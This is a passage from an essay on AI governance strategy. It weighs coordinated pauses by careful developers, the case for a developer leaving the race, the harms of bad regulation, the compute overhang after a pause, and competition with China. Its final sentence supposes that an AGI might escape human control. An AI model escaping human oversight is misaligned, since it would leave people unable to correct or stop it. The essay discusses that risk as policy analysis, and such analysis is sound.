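This strategy suits weak institutions better than racing does, because it aims to fix their weakness. But AI research may be fully automated within two or three years. If building capacity takes that long, the government may still be preparing when it needs to act. Someone must also decide to use the new powers, and companies would still be racing in the meantime. Winter and Bullock expected in April 2026 that governments would probably not need to intervene dramatically at short notice. After the incidents of that summer, a government following their advice would have good reason to adopt some simple limits while it builds capacity.

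### Spending a lead, or leaving the race

A company can use its lead to work on safety without any government's help. The lead that matters, as Greenblatt measures it, is over companies less willing to spend time on safety. If the three leading developers were all careful and a few weeks apart, each could pause for only a few weeks alone, but together they could pause until the first careless company caught up, perhaps six months or more if that company was Chinese. Allowing the careful companies to coordinate could therefore gain more time for safety than having them race each other to get further ahead.

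Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out of the race even if others continue. It may think it would be wrong to be the one that destroys humanity, whatever others do. It may want to slightly reduce the pressure on rivals, or to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It could also put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away.

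With the earlier figures, a careful developer that races has an even chance of winning, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.475. If it leaves the race, a rival wins and the overall chance falls to 0.40. Its published research would then have to raise rivals' chance of aligning AGI by 7.5 percentage points to make up the difference. That is a lot for one company, but the required increase is smaller if racing itself makes AGI less safe.

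Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need frontier models to study. That argument is weaker now that the best model anyone can download is only about three months behind the best public ones. A company that left the race could do much of its research on downloaded models, although it would miss dangers that first appear in unreleased systems. It would have more trouble paying for the work, because safety research needs a lot of computing power and a company without a leading product would have fewer customers. Public funding could solve this, and a government can award grants even if it can't regulate AI.

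### When restraint does harm

Bad rules can be worse than none. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation made nuclear power plants too expensive, and that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people died from breathing the smoke of dirtier fuels as a result. They also warn that governments find it hard to change a system of regulation once they have adopted it.

A government could also use a power to stop AI companies for purposes other than safety. In the spring of 2026, when the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic, a hostile administration could have used such a power to block the company's models as punishment. Court review and the defined process that Amodei wants would limit this danger.

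Carlsmith worries that a badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. A pause after a false alarm might make voters dismiss the next alarm. One of Karnofsky's critics predicted instead that even a short early pause would have made later ones much more likely. Neither side has much evidence, because no government has yet tried a pause.

Progress can also build up during a pause. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years, while each year their stock of chips doubles and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The first model after the pause could use 36 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, people would have seen a model with a sixfold increase in between and learned from its faults. Limiting the computing power used for research would reduce this danger by slowing algorithmic progress too,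 but chips would still accumulate. Leicht prefers slower, continuous progress over a halt, partly because developers might resume from a worse position.

The most direct argument for speed is that slowing down could help authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term chance of catastrophe, because research would continue elsewhere. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down and stay ahead if they also deny China chips and remote access to data centres, protect their models from theft, and stop rivals from training on those models' answers. These measures could allow a longer slowdown, but Chinese models are only months behind, so the measures would have to work very well to allow one that lasted years. A long slowdown by democracies alone could give China the lead. How bad that would be depends on whether a Chinese AGI would be more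 likely to escape human control, or would only serve a government that its rivals fear.
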